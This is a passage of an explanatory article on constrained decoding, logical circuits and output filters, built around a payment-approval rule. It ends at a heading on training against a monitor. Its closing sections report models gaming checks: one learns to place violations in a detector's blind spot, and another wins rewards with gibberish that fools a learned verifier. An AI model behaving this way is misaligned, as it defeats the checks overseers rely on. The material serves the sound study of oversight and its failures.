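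Checking the whole vocabulary at every step was too slow for this method, and in experiments every task hit the five-minute limit. Instead, the model draws a token and the checker tests only that one. If the token is invalid, its probability is set to zero and the model draws again. This gives the same token probabilities as masking the full vocabulary, but usually takes only one check. With the smallest model, the first draw was valid 99.4% of the time.

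On tasks that asked for new TypeScript programs or translations from Python, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on one benchmark and 52% on another. Perfect enforcement of syntax would have removed only 9% and 5%. Because the checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues used the constraints only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without them. Their figures therefore measure how well type constraints repair failures, which is an easier test than constraining every program from the start.

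Biagiola and colleagues ran the harder test with the same six models. The smallest model hit the token limit in 2–7% of its constrained attempts and the time limit in another 3–7%, but it almost never hit either limit without constraints. Excluding attempts that hit a limit, only 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid.

### What the guarantee covers

Generation starts with an empty text that can be extended into a valid output. The mask allows a token only if the text can still be completed validly afterward, and it allows the end marker only when the text is already a complete, valid output. Any output that reaches the end marker is therefore valid. If the vocabulary includes every character as a token, the model also can't get stuck, because it can always spell out a valid ending. None of this depends on how well the model was trained or what objective it has.

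This guarantee assumes that the engine identifies the valid tokens correctly. Mündler and colleagues prove this for a small core language. For TypeScript, they relied on about 400 tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler, which has more than 427,000 lines of code. The invalid programs in Biagiola and colleagues' results suggest that the checker and the compiler still sometimes differ on which programs are valid.

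The output also has to be complete, because services limit how many tokens a model may write, and an order that stops at `{"A":"yes","N":"` is not valid JSON. Mündler and colleagues attribute the compilation errors that remained under type constraints to unfinished programs. In one case, a model tried to call `sort` on a number, which has no such operation. The mask steered it to `toString`, and it then added one conversion after another until it ran out of tokens.

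Payment orders can avoid this problem because the company knows the length of the longest of the five and can set the limit above it. This works only if the schema also rules out unlimited spaces between the fields. OpenAI warns that its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, may produce endless whitespace if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON.

Finally, the grammar has to encode the rules its author intended. A schema that lists A, N and S as three independent yes/no fields permits all eight orders, including the three that break the payment rule, and an engine that enforces the schema perfectly will still let those three through.

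### Structured outputs in commercial services

The large AI companies now sell constrained decoding under the name *structured outputs*. Their services accept only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON. OpenAI's documentation sets these conditions, among others:

- The top level must be an object with named fields, not a choice between alternatives.
- Every field is compulsory, though a developer can allow the value "null" to imitate an optional one.
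- The model can't add fields that the schema doesn't mention.
- A schema can have at most 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values.

OpenAI allows alternatives below the top level of a schema, so a developer can express the payment rule by wrapping the order in an outer field. OpenAI also supports ranges for numbers and patterns for text, but not for *fine-tuned* models, which customers have trained further on their own data. A request with an unsupported schema returns an error, which is better than quietly ignoring part of the rule.

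Even with a supported schema, the output may not match it. The model can refuse a request for safety reasons, in which case the refusal arrives in a separate field. This exception is deliberate, because a model that could write only payment orders could not decline a fraudulent request. The token limit or a content filter may also cut the output short, and OpenAI expects developers to write code for these cases. OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model to return empty values instead.

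Anthropic's *Structured outputs* likewise promises valid results through constrained decoding, for models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1. The feature covers JSON replies and the inputs a model sends to *tools*, the outside programs it can call. It also supports only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's Python library adapts the developer's schema before sending it and validates the response afterwards, so this approach combines construction with a check.

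Amazon's cloud service Bedrock also rejects unsupported schemas with an error, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. Google's *Structured outputs* describes the equivalent feature for its Gemini models. Google announced support for more of JSON Schema in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, along with closer adherence to field order, which matters for rules like the one on payments.

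### Speed

Masking adds time for preparing the schema and for generating each token. Chavan (2026) measured both delays in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, using 14 tasks and five small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. XGrammar took 4–8 milliseconds to prepare a schema. Outlines took 2.0–4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. On four of the five models, XGrammar slowed generation by 1.6–3.7% and Outlines by 9–13%. Both engines raised the share of outputs that matched the schema to 100% on every model, from as low as 78.6% without constraints.

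Dong and colleagues report a similarly small slowdown for XGrammar. With Llama 3.1, the time per token rose from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request and from 9.0 to 9.2 for a batch of 16. The slowdown is small partly because the engine computes the next mask on the CPU while the GPU is still running the model. In a separate comparison on one server program, they measured 6.8 milliseconds per token with XGrammar and 44.2 with Outlines. Chavan found a much smaller gap, so how much a slower engine delays generation evidently depends a good deal on the software around it.

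Willard and Louf considered the preparation time effectively irrelevant because it falls outside generation. That is reasonable for a company that uses one payment schema all year, but not for an agent whose tools, and therefore schemas, change between requests. Commercial services store prepared schemas for reuse, so only the first request with each schema is slow. In 2024 OpenAI said this delay was under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones, and AWS allows for up to a few minutes.

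Type constraints add more running time. Mündler and colleagues measured an average increase of 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other. Their checker is an unoptimized Python prototype, and they expect an optimized version to be considerably faster.

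## How logical rules are compiled into circuits that guarantee valid outputs

Token masks suit text because a language model writes it from left to right. Many other networks output all their labels at once, such as every category that applies to a photograph or every square on a route across a map. If a rule connects the labels, a system that removes the invalid combinations also has to divide the probability of each valid one by the total probability of all valid ones. That total is easy to compute for a table of eight payment orders, but 100 yes/no labels have about 10³⁰ combinations.

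*Knowledge compilation* avoids this addition by translating the rule once, in advance, into a form that lets a computer answer later questions quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen such forms by how compact they are and which questions they make easy. All are logical *circuits*. Each input at the bottom of a circuit is a statement that a particular field is "yes" or "no", and the AND and OR gates above combine these statements until a single gate at the top gives the answer. Gates can share the result of a lower gate, so a part that recurs in the rule needs to appear only once in the circuit.

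### Why the shape of the circuit matters

The payment rule is S ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬N), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for S (sign-off), 0.3 for A (a large amount) and 0.2 for N (a new recipient), and treats the three fields as independent. Multiplying probabilities at each AND and adding them at each OR counts approved small payments to known recipients twice, because they satisfy both sides of the OR. The result is 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.16, which can't be a probability.

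Splitting the rule by the value of S removes the overlap:

(S ∧ (A ∨ ¬A) ∧ (N ∨ ¬N)) ∨ (¬S ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬N)

The same arithmetic now gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.824, which is the correct valid mass. It works because this circuit has three properties:

- *Decomposability* means that the inputs of an AND gate have no fields in common, which is what justifies multiplying. The payment rule is also equivalent to (¬A ∨ S) ∧ (¬N ∨ S), where S appears on both sides. The two sides hold with probabilities 0.88 and 0.92, but their product, about 0.810, is too low, because an approval satisfies both at once.
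- *Determinism* means that no order satisfies more than one input of the same OR gate, which justifies adding.
- *Smoothness* means that all the inputs of an OR gate mention the same fields. This matters for counting. If every input has the value 1, the circuit counts the valid orders: 1 × 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Without the seemingly pointless (A ∨ ¬A) and (N ∨ ¬N), it would give 2.

The computer visits each gate once, so computing time grows in proportion to the circuit's size. According to *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024), computing the valid mass directly from a formula is, in general, at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Compilation only moves this difficulty to the preparation stage, and for some rules the circuit is impractically large.

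Darwiche and Marquis show that adding smoothness takes little computation, while decomposability and determinism are hard to obtain. Decomposability alone is enough to quickly check whether a partly completed order can still become valid, which is the only check a mask requires. Among the forms they study, only the deterministic ones also allow fast counting.

### The payment order after conditioning

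Dividing each valid order's probability by 0.824 gives the network's distribution conditioned on the rule. The table compares this distribution with the result of a mask that fills in A, then N, then S.

| S | A | N | Original | Conditioned | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.336 | 0.408 | 0.336 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.240 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.140 |
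| yes | yes | yes | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| no | no | no | 0.224 | 0.272 | 0.224 |
| three invalid orders | | | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods remove the invalid orders. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid order by the same factor, so the order with all three fields "no" goes from 0.224 to about 0.272. The mask leaves that order at 0.224 and turns each invalid order into its approved counterpart.

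Conditioning is the right choice for finding what the network would produce given that its output satisfies the rule. But it lowers the probability of a large payment from 0.30 to about 0.22, because large payments are more often invalid. If the company already knows the amount and the recipient, it should enter A and N as fixed and condition only S. This requires no extra computation in a circuit, since the inputs for a known field are just 1 and 0.

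### Decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* is a circuit laid out as a series of yes/no questions. For the payment rule, the first question is whether the order has sign-off. An order with sign-off is valid. For an order without it, the next questions are whether the amount is large and then whether the recipient is new, and a "yes" to either makes the order invalid. Each question splits the orders into two groups that don't overlap, so the circuit is deterministic. In an *ordered* diagram, the questions come in the same order on every path and never repeat, which also makes the circuit decomposable.

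Such a diagram can be far smaller than the table it replaces. If the company had 20 warning signs instead of two, each requiring sign-off, the table would have more than two million rows and the diagram only 21 questions. Darwiche and Marquis show that a fixed order also makes it easy to combine two rules, or to test whether an old and a new version of a rule permit the same outputs. Some rules, however, have no compact ordered diagram even though they have a compact circuit of a less restricted kind.

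A *sentential decision diagram* can branch on a whole condition instead of a single field. For payments, it could first test whether at least one of A and N is "yes", which has probability 0.44. If so, S must be "yes"; otherwise S can be anything. The valid mass is again 0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.824. A tree called a *vtree* determines how the diagram groups the fields, here with A and N on one side and S on the other. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond*, note that these diagrams generalize ordered binary decision diagrams and can be exponentially smaller.

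Designers normally leave the construction to a compiler, because a circuit built by hand can count the same output twice. Ahmed and colleagues, whose 2022 work on network layers came up earlier, explain compilation with a rule of the same shape as the payment rule: if a picture has the label "cat" or "dog", it must also have "animal". They write out one OR with "cat, with or without dog" on one side and "dog, with or without cat" on the other. A picture of both animals satisfies both sides, so a circuit with that structure would count it twice. Branching first on "animal", as the payment circuit does on S, avoids this.

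### Probabilistic circuits

Independent probabilities describe most data poorly. For instance, large payments may go to new recipients more often than small ones do. A *probabilistic circuit* can represent such dependencies. It has the same layout as a logical circuit, but with products in place of ANDs and weighted sums in place of ORs. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) defines both as the same kind of graph, with logical circuits using arithmetic on true and false and probabilistic circuits using arithmetic on non-negative numbers.

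Each input is a simple distribution over a single field. A product combines parts as if they were independent, and a weighted sum mixes alternatives. Suppose 70% of payment requests are routine and 30% are unusual. In routine requests, A and N are each "yes" 10% of the time. In unusual requests, A is "yes" 80% of the time and N 50%. The fields are independent within each group, but the overall chance that both are "yes" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127. If the fields had the same overall rates but were independent across all requests, that chance would be only 0.068.

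If the circuit is smooth and decomposable, it can also compute the probability of values for any subset of fields in one pass, with the inputs for the other fields set to 1. A language model can't do this in one pass, because finding the probability of something later in the text requires summing over all the text that could come before it.

### A network layer that obeys the rule

The *semantic probabilistic layer* of Ahmed and colleagues replaces the last layer of a network and combines a probabilistic circuit with a compiled rule. For an input x, the probability of an output y is

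p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the network's own distribution over outputs, represented as a probabilistic circuit whose weights the network computes from x. The rule's circuit c returns 1 if the output obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the valid mass, the sum of q · c over all outputs. In the payment example, q is the original column of the table, Z is 0.824, and p is the conditioned column.

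The two circuits have to split up the fields in compatible ways so that they can be multiplied into a single smooth and decomposable circuit. Computing p then takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Every operation is differentiable, so ordinary training methods work through the layer. An invalid output has probability zero whatever the network's parameters are, because c multiplies it by zero.

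A second version of the layer uses only the rule's circuit, and the network sets the weights on its OR gates. For the payment order, the network would set the probability of the approved branch and the probabilities of A and N within that branch. Setting these to 0.728, 0.3 and 0.2 reproduces the conditioned column exactly. But three numbers can't describe every distribution over five orders, and this circuit can't represent one in which approved large payments go to new recipients more often than approved small ones do. Ahmed and colleagues address such limits by mixing copies of parts of the circuit that have different weights. The copies satisfy the same rule, so the outputs are still guaranteed to be valid.

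Users usually want the most probable output. A deterministic circuit finds it in one pass by taking the largest input at each OR instead of the sum. The extra copies make the circuit non-deterministic, so the layer has to approximate. It may miss the most probable valid output, but the output it returns is still valid.

### Penalizing violations instead

The same compiled circuit can also compute a training penalty. This penalty, called *semantic loss*, is the negative logarithm of the total probability the network gives to valid outputs, and it is added to the usual training objective. In the payment example it is −ln 0.824, or about 0.19, and it would fall to zero if the network gave invalid orders no probability. The penalty pushes the network towards valid outputs during training, but nothing enforces the rule afterwards.

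Semantic loss also assumes that the network's outputs are independent for a given input, so the valid mass of the payment order reaches 1 only if the network is certain that S is "yes", or certain that A and N are both "no". A network that is rightly unsure between an approved large payment and an unapproved small one can't express this without giving some probability to invalid orders. The penalty pushes it towards certainty, whether or not the evidence supports that. Lazzari and colleagues also warn of overconfidence in a small share of the valid outputs.

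Ahmed and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing. In the second, a network had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, given their ranking of six others. In the third, a network was given a terrain map from the computer game Warcraft II and had to find the easiest route across it.

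| Task | Method | Exactly right | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | No rule | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% |
| | Layer | 37.6% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | No rule | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 69.8% |
| | Layer | 20.8% | 100% |
| Warcraft routes | No rule | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| | Layer | 78.2% | 100% |

The layer got more whole outputs right in every case, although most of its grid paths and rankings were still wrong despite being valid. On the Warcraft maps it got slightly fewer individual squares right than the network without a rule, 96.3% against 97.7%. A network can get nearly every square right and still leave a gap in the route, so accuracy on single labels is a poor measure of whether the whole output is usable.

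Validity doesn't account for all of the gain. An earlier layer also guaranteed valid outputs, but the semantic probabilistic layer matched the full set of labels more often on 11 of 12 datasets with hierarchical categories, such as gene functions and medical images, and did about equally well on the twelfth. This improvement most likely comes from the circuit's ability to represent links between labels.

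One advantage of penalties is that a network trained with semantic loss doesn't need the circuit when it runs, so its speed doesn't depend on how complicated the rule is. Ahmed and colleagues used this in 2024 for networks that generate objects such as molecules and game levels. A penalty can also be weak, which is useful if the rule is unreliable, because a layer that enforces a wrong rule can never give a right answer that breaks it.

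### Rules from ontologies

Experts in fields such as medicine often record what they know in an *ontology*, a list of categories and relations with rules for how they fit together. Lazzari and colleagues extended both methods to ontologies written in a *description logic*, a family of formal languages designed for this purpose. In their running example, artists and record labels are separate categories, only artists can influence artists, and only artists can sign to labels. A program that extracts facts from biographies should therefore never report that the label Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths.

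An ontology can describe any number of individuals, whereas a circuit has a fixed set of inputs. The method therefore describes two individuals at a time, using the categories of each and the relations between them. It starts with a formula that permits too many such pairs and repeatedly removes those that can't belong to any consistent world, until there are none left to remove. Even the small music example needs 14 yes/no variables.

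For the main experiment, the researchers generated an ontology with ten categories and five relations, and four artificial datasets for it. An ordinary network's predictions were consistent with the ontology 0.7% to 31% of the time, depending on the dataset. Semantic loss raised this to at least 97.8%, and the layer raised it to 100%. Semantic loss barely changed how often predictions were entirely right, while the layer raised that rate from 13% to 22% on one dataset and from 31% to 50% on another. A fourth method, DeepProbLog, which combines networks with logic programs, was consistent at least 99.8% of the time but got no more than about 5% of predictions entirely right.

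The semantic loss penalty made no clear difference when the network was given the categories and had to predict only the relations. The ordinary network was consistent 69–89% of the time in this setting, and the layer still reached 100%. The data were synthetic, drawn from a randomly generated ontology, so they are a better test of the method than a guide to results on real biographies. Some larger ontologies also failed to compile within the ten-minute limit. *Casper* (2026) aims to provide the same guarantee at a larger scale, with a layer that projects a network's output onto the rule and needs no engineering for each new problem.

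### Steering a language model with a circuit

Language models are much too complicated to turn into circuits of this kind, so one solution is to divide the work. *CircuitSynth* (2026), a system for generating artificial data, uses a probabilistic version of a sentential decision diagram to choose the content and a language model to put it into words. A company could use such a system to choose a valid payment order and write the accompanying letter. The order would be guaranteed valid, but the letter could still misstate it.

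*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which lets the language model write everything and uses a circuit to look ahead. A mask doesn't account for how likely the model is to satisfy the rule after each token the mask allows. If a sentence must end with "in the park", a mask allows almost any token at the start, because the model can add the phrase later. The result may be a sentence about something else with "in the park" stuck on the end, as happened when Zhang and colleagues tried a masking tool. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

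To look ahead, Ctrl-G chooses each token with a probability proportional to

p(token | text so far) × p(rule satisfied | text so far, token).

Van den Broeck (2026), in *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs*, gives an example with the phrase "It's a pain" and a requirement that the text not be toxic. The first factor is the language model's probability for the next word, which is 0.3 for "in" and 0.1 for "to". The second is the probability that the text stays non-toxic, which is 0.1 after "in" and 0.8 after "to". The products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "to" becomes the more likely choice.

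The second factor is the hard one to compute because it covers every possible continuation. Ctrl-G estimates it with a *hidden Markov model*, a simple kind of probabilistic circuit for sequences. Such a model moves at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state, so its future output depends only on its current state. Zhang and colleagues *distilled* one from a language model with 7 billion parameters, meaning they trained it to imitate the larger model, using 5 million samples of the larger model's text. The distilled model had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters.

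The user states the rule as a finite automaton, the same device that enforced the payment schema. Ctrl-G then works backwards from the last position in the text:

1. At the last position, the chance of satisfying the rule is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.
2. At the position before, the chance for each pair of hidden state and automaton state is an average of the values already computed, weighted by how likely each next step is.
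3. This continues back to the start, which produces a table that Ctrl-G consults as it generates text.

The total time is O(nmh²), growing linearly with the number of tokens in the text (n) and transitions in the automaton (m), and quadratically with the number of hidden states in the model (h). The user can change the rule without retraining anything.

The two models can be multiplied because both process the text in the same direction, so they split it up in the same way. Van den Broeck reports a newer theorem that extends this to multiplying a hidden Markov model by an unambiguous context-free grammar, which can describe nested formats such as JSON.

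### Why a poor estimate can't break the rule

A hidden Markov model is a crude imitation of a language model, so its estimates will often be wrong, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their accuracy. Each estimate is a sum over the continuations that satisfy the rule. If a token leaves no such continuation, the sum has no terms and is exactly zero, whatever the hidden Markov model's parameters are.

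Errors affect only the choice among tokens that can still lead to a valid text, so they can make the text worse but not invalid. The hidden Markov model must give every possible continuation some probability, or Ctrl-G could also block valid text. Since the calculation has a fixed maximum length, it accounts for the token limit too. A token that leaves too few tokens to satisfy the rule gets zero probability, whereas an ordinary mask can let a model run out of tokens before satisfying it.

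A comparison with GeLaTo, Ctrl-G's predecessor, supports this separation between validity and quality. In a test that required sentences to include certain words, both systems included them every time. But Ctrl-G could use a much larger hidden Markov model, and its sentences were closer to human-written ones, scoring 31.5 to GeLaTo's 29.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts.

### Story editing and arithmetic

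Zhang and colleagues also asked people to judge Ctrl-G on 800 story passages. The systems had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it, usually while including certain phrases, keeping to a word limit, or both. Three annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. The last column of the table shows how often a text obeyed the rules and scored above 3.

| Task | System | Average rating | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed and rated above 3 |
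|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Fill a gap | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, but Ctrl-G did better overall with a far smaller model. Today's models follow instructions much more reliably than GPT-4 did, so the gap would probably be smaller now. The researchers also didn't compare Ctrl-G with the obvious alternative of generating drafts and discarding those that break the rules. Each system generated 128 drafts per passage, but the researchers kept the most probable one without first removing invalid drafts. Checking for a phrase or counting words is trivial, and GPT-4 would often have produced at least one valid draft in 128 attempts. The experiment therefore shows only that Ctrl-G beats instructions alone.

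A rule can also improve reasoning slightly. In one school problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and someone buys 16. The unrestricted model answered $24. When Ctrl-G made it use every number, it calculated that each pair costs $8 and correctly answered $64. Without the rule, the model failed to use every number in 293 of 1,319 test problems. On those problems, with a majority vote over 16 attempts, the rule raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%. The model still got most of them wrong because using every number is only a rough sign of sound reasoning.

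*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to steer the reasoning a model tries during reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers. It distils the hidden Markov model from the language model once, before this training, and uses it for every rule. The hidden Markov model presumably becomes a less accurate copy as the language model changes, but by the argument above this can't make the steered text invalid.

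### Choosing actions within limits

The same approach works for actions. In *offline* reinforcement learning, a system learns from recordings of past behaviour and can't try actions itself. A common method is to train a sequence model on the recordings and use it to look for actions that lead to high rewards. *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a probabilistic circuit that estimates the chance of a high reward before the action is complete.

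The test used simulated robots with a limit on the force at certain foot joints. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but a sequence model sets the joint forces one after another, so it chooses the earlier ones without accounting for limits on later ones. The circuit can condition on all the limits from the start. With it, the average score rose from 100.0 to 109.6 on one robot, from 77.8 to 81.9 on another and from 103.6 to 105.1 on the third. The last two gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

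Some conditions are harder to handle than a limit on force. Liu and colleagues prove that conditioning on a high *expected* reward is NP-hard, even for a very simple distribution in which any individual probability is easy to compute. No known method is therefore fast in every case, so their system approximates that part and discards candidates that fall short. An inaccurate circuit also leads to worse actions. The force limit applies only at the joint, so a robot that respects it can still fall over.

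## The argument for checking outputs after they are produced

Checking an output after it is produced requires only that a person or a detector recognize a bad one. Masks and circuits work only if someone has already written the rule down, and nobody has managed to do that for much of what people want from AI. A manager who reads the letter that goes with a payment can often tell whether it is misleading, but couldn't write a grammar that excludes every misleading letter.

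*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) points out that many of the tasks people most want language models to do well, such as giving medical advice, have no ground truth to check an answer against. Morality is an extreme case. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) observes that people have tried and failed for years, perhaps millennia, to capture it in a concise set of exact rules.

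Even a property that looks simple can be hard to write down. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that use hand-written rules to decide whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, because a rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". They did worse on answers from stronger models, and on general science questions one accepted only 47% of correct answers. Adding a language model as a second check raised the share of correct answers accepted on one mathematics dataset from 84% to 92%. In a separate training experiment, a model trained with both kinds of check averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, against 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

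Detectors are also easy to change. A company that discovers a new kind of fraud can update its detector the same day, while a restriction built into a network's layers may require retraining. A mask can also be replaced without retraining, if someone can write the new rule. A check on finished outputs can use tools that a mask can't. To constrain TypeScript generation, Mündler and colleagues had to write an incremental type checker that imitates the official compiler, whereas a filter can run the compiler itself. The generator also keeps its full ability, so it can still produce good outputs that an incomplete restriction would have blocked.

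### An exact filter accepts the same outputs as a mask

Suppose the company lets its model write any of the eight payment orders, discards any draft that breaks the rule, and asks for another until one is valid. This procedure, called *rejection sampling*, can return only the same five valid orders that a mask allows. When the rule is exact, both methods therefore give the same guarantee about what leaves the system.

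The two methods return those orders with different frequencies. Let P(y) be the model's probability of an output y, and let Z be the valid mass. The probability that rejection sampling returns a valid y on try k is (1 − Z)^(k−1) × P(y), because the first k − 1 drafts must be invalid and the next must be y. Summing over all k gives P(y) / Z, the exact conditional distribution. For the payment order, this reproduces the conditioned column of the earlier table.

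A mask divides by the valid mass αᵢ at each step i, so it gives a valid text y of n tokens the probability P(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ). That product differs between valid texts, so masking changes their relative frequencies. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, note that drawing more samples doesn't reduce this distortion.

The price of the exact distribution is extra drafts, on average 1/Z of them for each valid output.

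| Valid mass | Average number of tries | Chance that ten tries all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.824 (the payment order) | 1.2 | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.004 | 250 | 96% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 99.999% |

The middle row comes from a real case, in which Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 drafts followed the grammar. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, a 2025 paper, relates the computation required to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the conditional distribution lies from the original. This divergence equals −ln Z, the same quantity as the semantic loss, and the number of tries grows exponentially with it. Filtering therefore takes little computation when the model already follows the rule most of the time.

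Some methods reduce the computation needed without giving up the exact distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a sampler that records beginnings that can't lead to a valid text and avoids them on later tries. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues combine construction with a later test. Their program writes a text under a mask, cuts it at a random point and rewrites the rest, again under the mask. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, weighted by how probable each is under the model. Every version is valid, and the distribution approaches the exact one as the program repeats these steps.

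### What construction changes besides cost

A filter that holds each order until the check is complete prevents harm as well as a mask does, but many checks run later because careful checking is slow. ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes that a good detector might take much longer to run than the model it checks, so developers couldn't use it on every output. If an auditor examines a sample of last week's payments, the money is already gone. A rule built into the system leaves no time for a violation to do harm before someone finds it.

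Rejection sampling can also end without an order to send, because the company has to limit the number of tries and all of them may fail. A mask always produces a valid order if the model has enough tokens to finish, even when the request is fraudulent.

Unlike a mask, a filter produces a record of violations. If 17.6% of drafts break the payment rule, the company learns that its model often skips approval, which Arbital would treat as a sign that some assumption is wrong. With a mask, engineers would see this only if they also logged the valid mass at each step. But if developers penalize the recorded violations in training, the model can earn more reward either by obeying the rule or by learning to violate it in ways that the check misses. The model can't do the latter if the check is exact, and with a mask there are no violations to penalize.

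### A detector that misses one violation in fifty

Suppose that 10% of drafts are bad and that the detector misses 2% of the bad ones but never rejects a good one. Out of 100,000 drafts, it passes 90,000 good ones and 200 bad ones. The bad share falls from 10% of all drafts to 200 / 90,200, or about 0.22%, of those that pass.

If an optimizer has 1,000 passing drafts to choose from, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − 0.0022)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 89%. If bad drafts score higher, the optimizer will choose one whenever it can. The probability of sending a bad order then rises from 0.22% to about 89%, even though the detector is no less accurate.

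This calculation assumes that the drafts are independent, that the detector is equally likely to miss any violation, and that the optimizer prefers every bad draft to every good one. An optimizer with no such preference would pick a bad draft only 0.22% of the time. The result depends heavily on the misses being independent, but hardly at all on false alarms. If the detector also rejected 5% of good drafts, the 0.22% would rise to 0.23%.

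| Detectors | Bad share of passing drafts | Chance of at least one bad draft in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One, with independent misses | 0.22% | 89% |
| Two, with misses independent of each other | 0.004% | 4% |
| Two that miss exactly the same drafts | 0.22% | 89% |
| One that misses every violation on 2% of requests and none on the rest | about 0.2% | 2% |

The last row assumes that all 1,000 drafts answer the same request. The detector catches everything on most requests and nothing on a few, so a single batch is much safer than when misses are independent. But a company that handles 1,000 requests a day will get about 20 on which the detector catches nothing. If the blind spot depends on something the model controls, such as wording, the model can learn to put all its violations there. The share of bad drafts among those that pass would then rise to 10%.

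Adding detectors helps only to the extent that they fail in different cases. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many failure modes are common to several of them.

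### Why optimization can make a good detector worse

An imperfect detector doesn't have to fail under optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks outputs correctly, so choosing the highest does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

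| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common outputs correctly and overrates the rare one. A single draft has an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring of five drafts raises this to about 0.84, because the overrated output seldom appears among them. A test with five drafts would therefore show the score working well. With 100 drafts, the overrated output usually appears, and average quality falls to about 0.47.

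Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model not used in training graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is imperfect too, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the cheap judge's score rose.

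The proposed remedy leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always works. On the science questions, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by about 7 points, but the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

A detector's accuracy before it is used to train a model is a poor guide to how well it will work during that training. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to verify mathematics answers. On a fixed set of hard cases, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision also improved. But when they used it to train another model, that model began to get rewards after about 450 rounds by answering with a single bracket or a long run of gibberish.

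A different verifier, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of a much stronger judge's reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that an answer has more opportunity to mislead a verifier that writes out its reasoning. They also found that one ordinary model accepted meaningless symbols as correct 24% of the time in a direct test, even though nothing had exploited this weakness during training. The model being trained may have been too weak to find it, in which case a stronger one might succeed.

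### Training against a monitor

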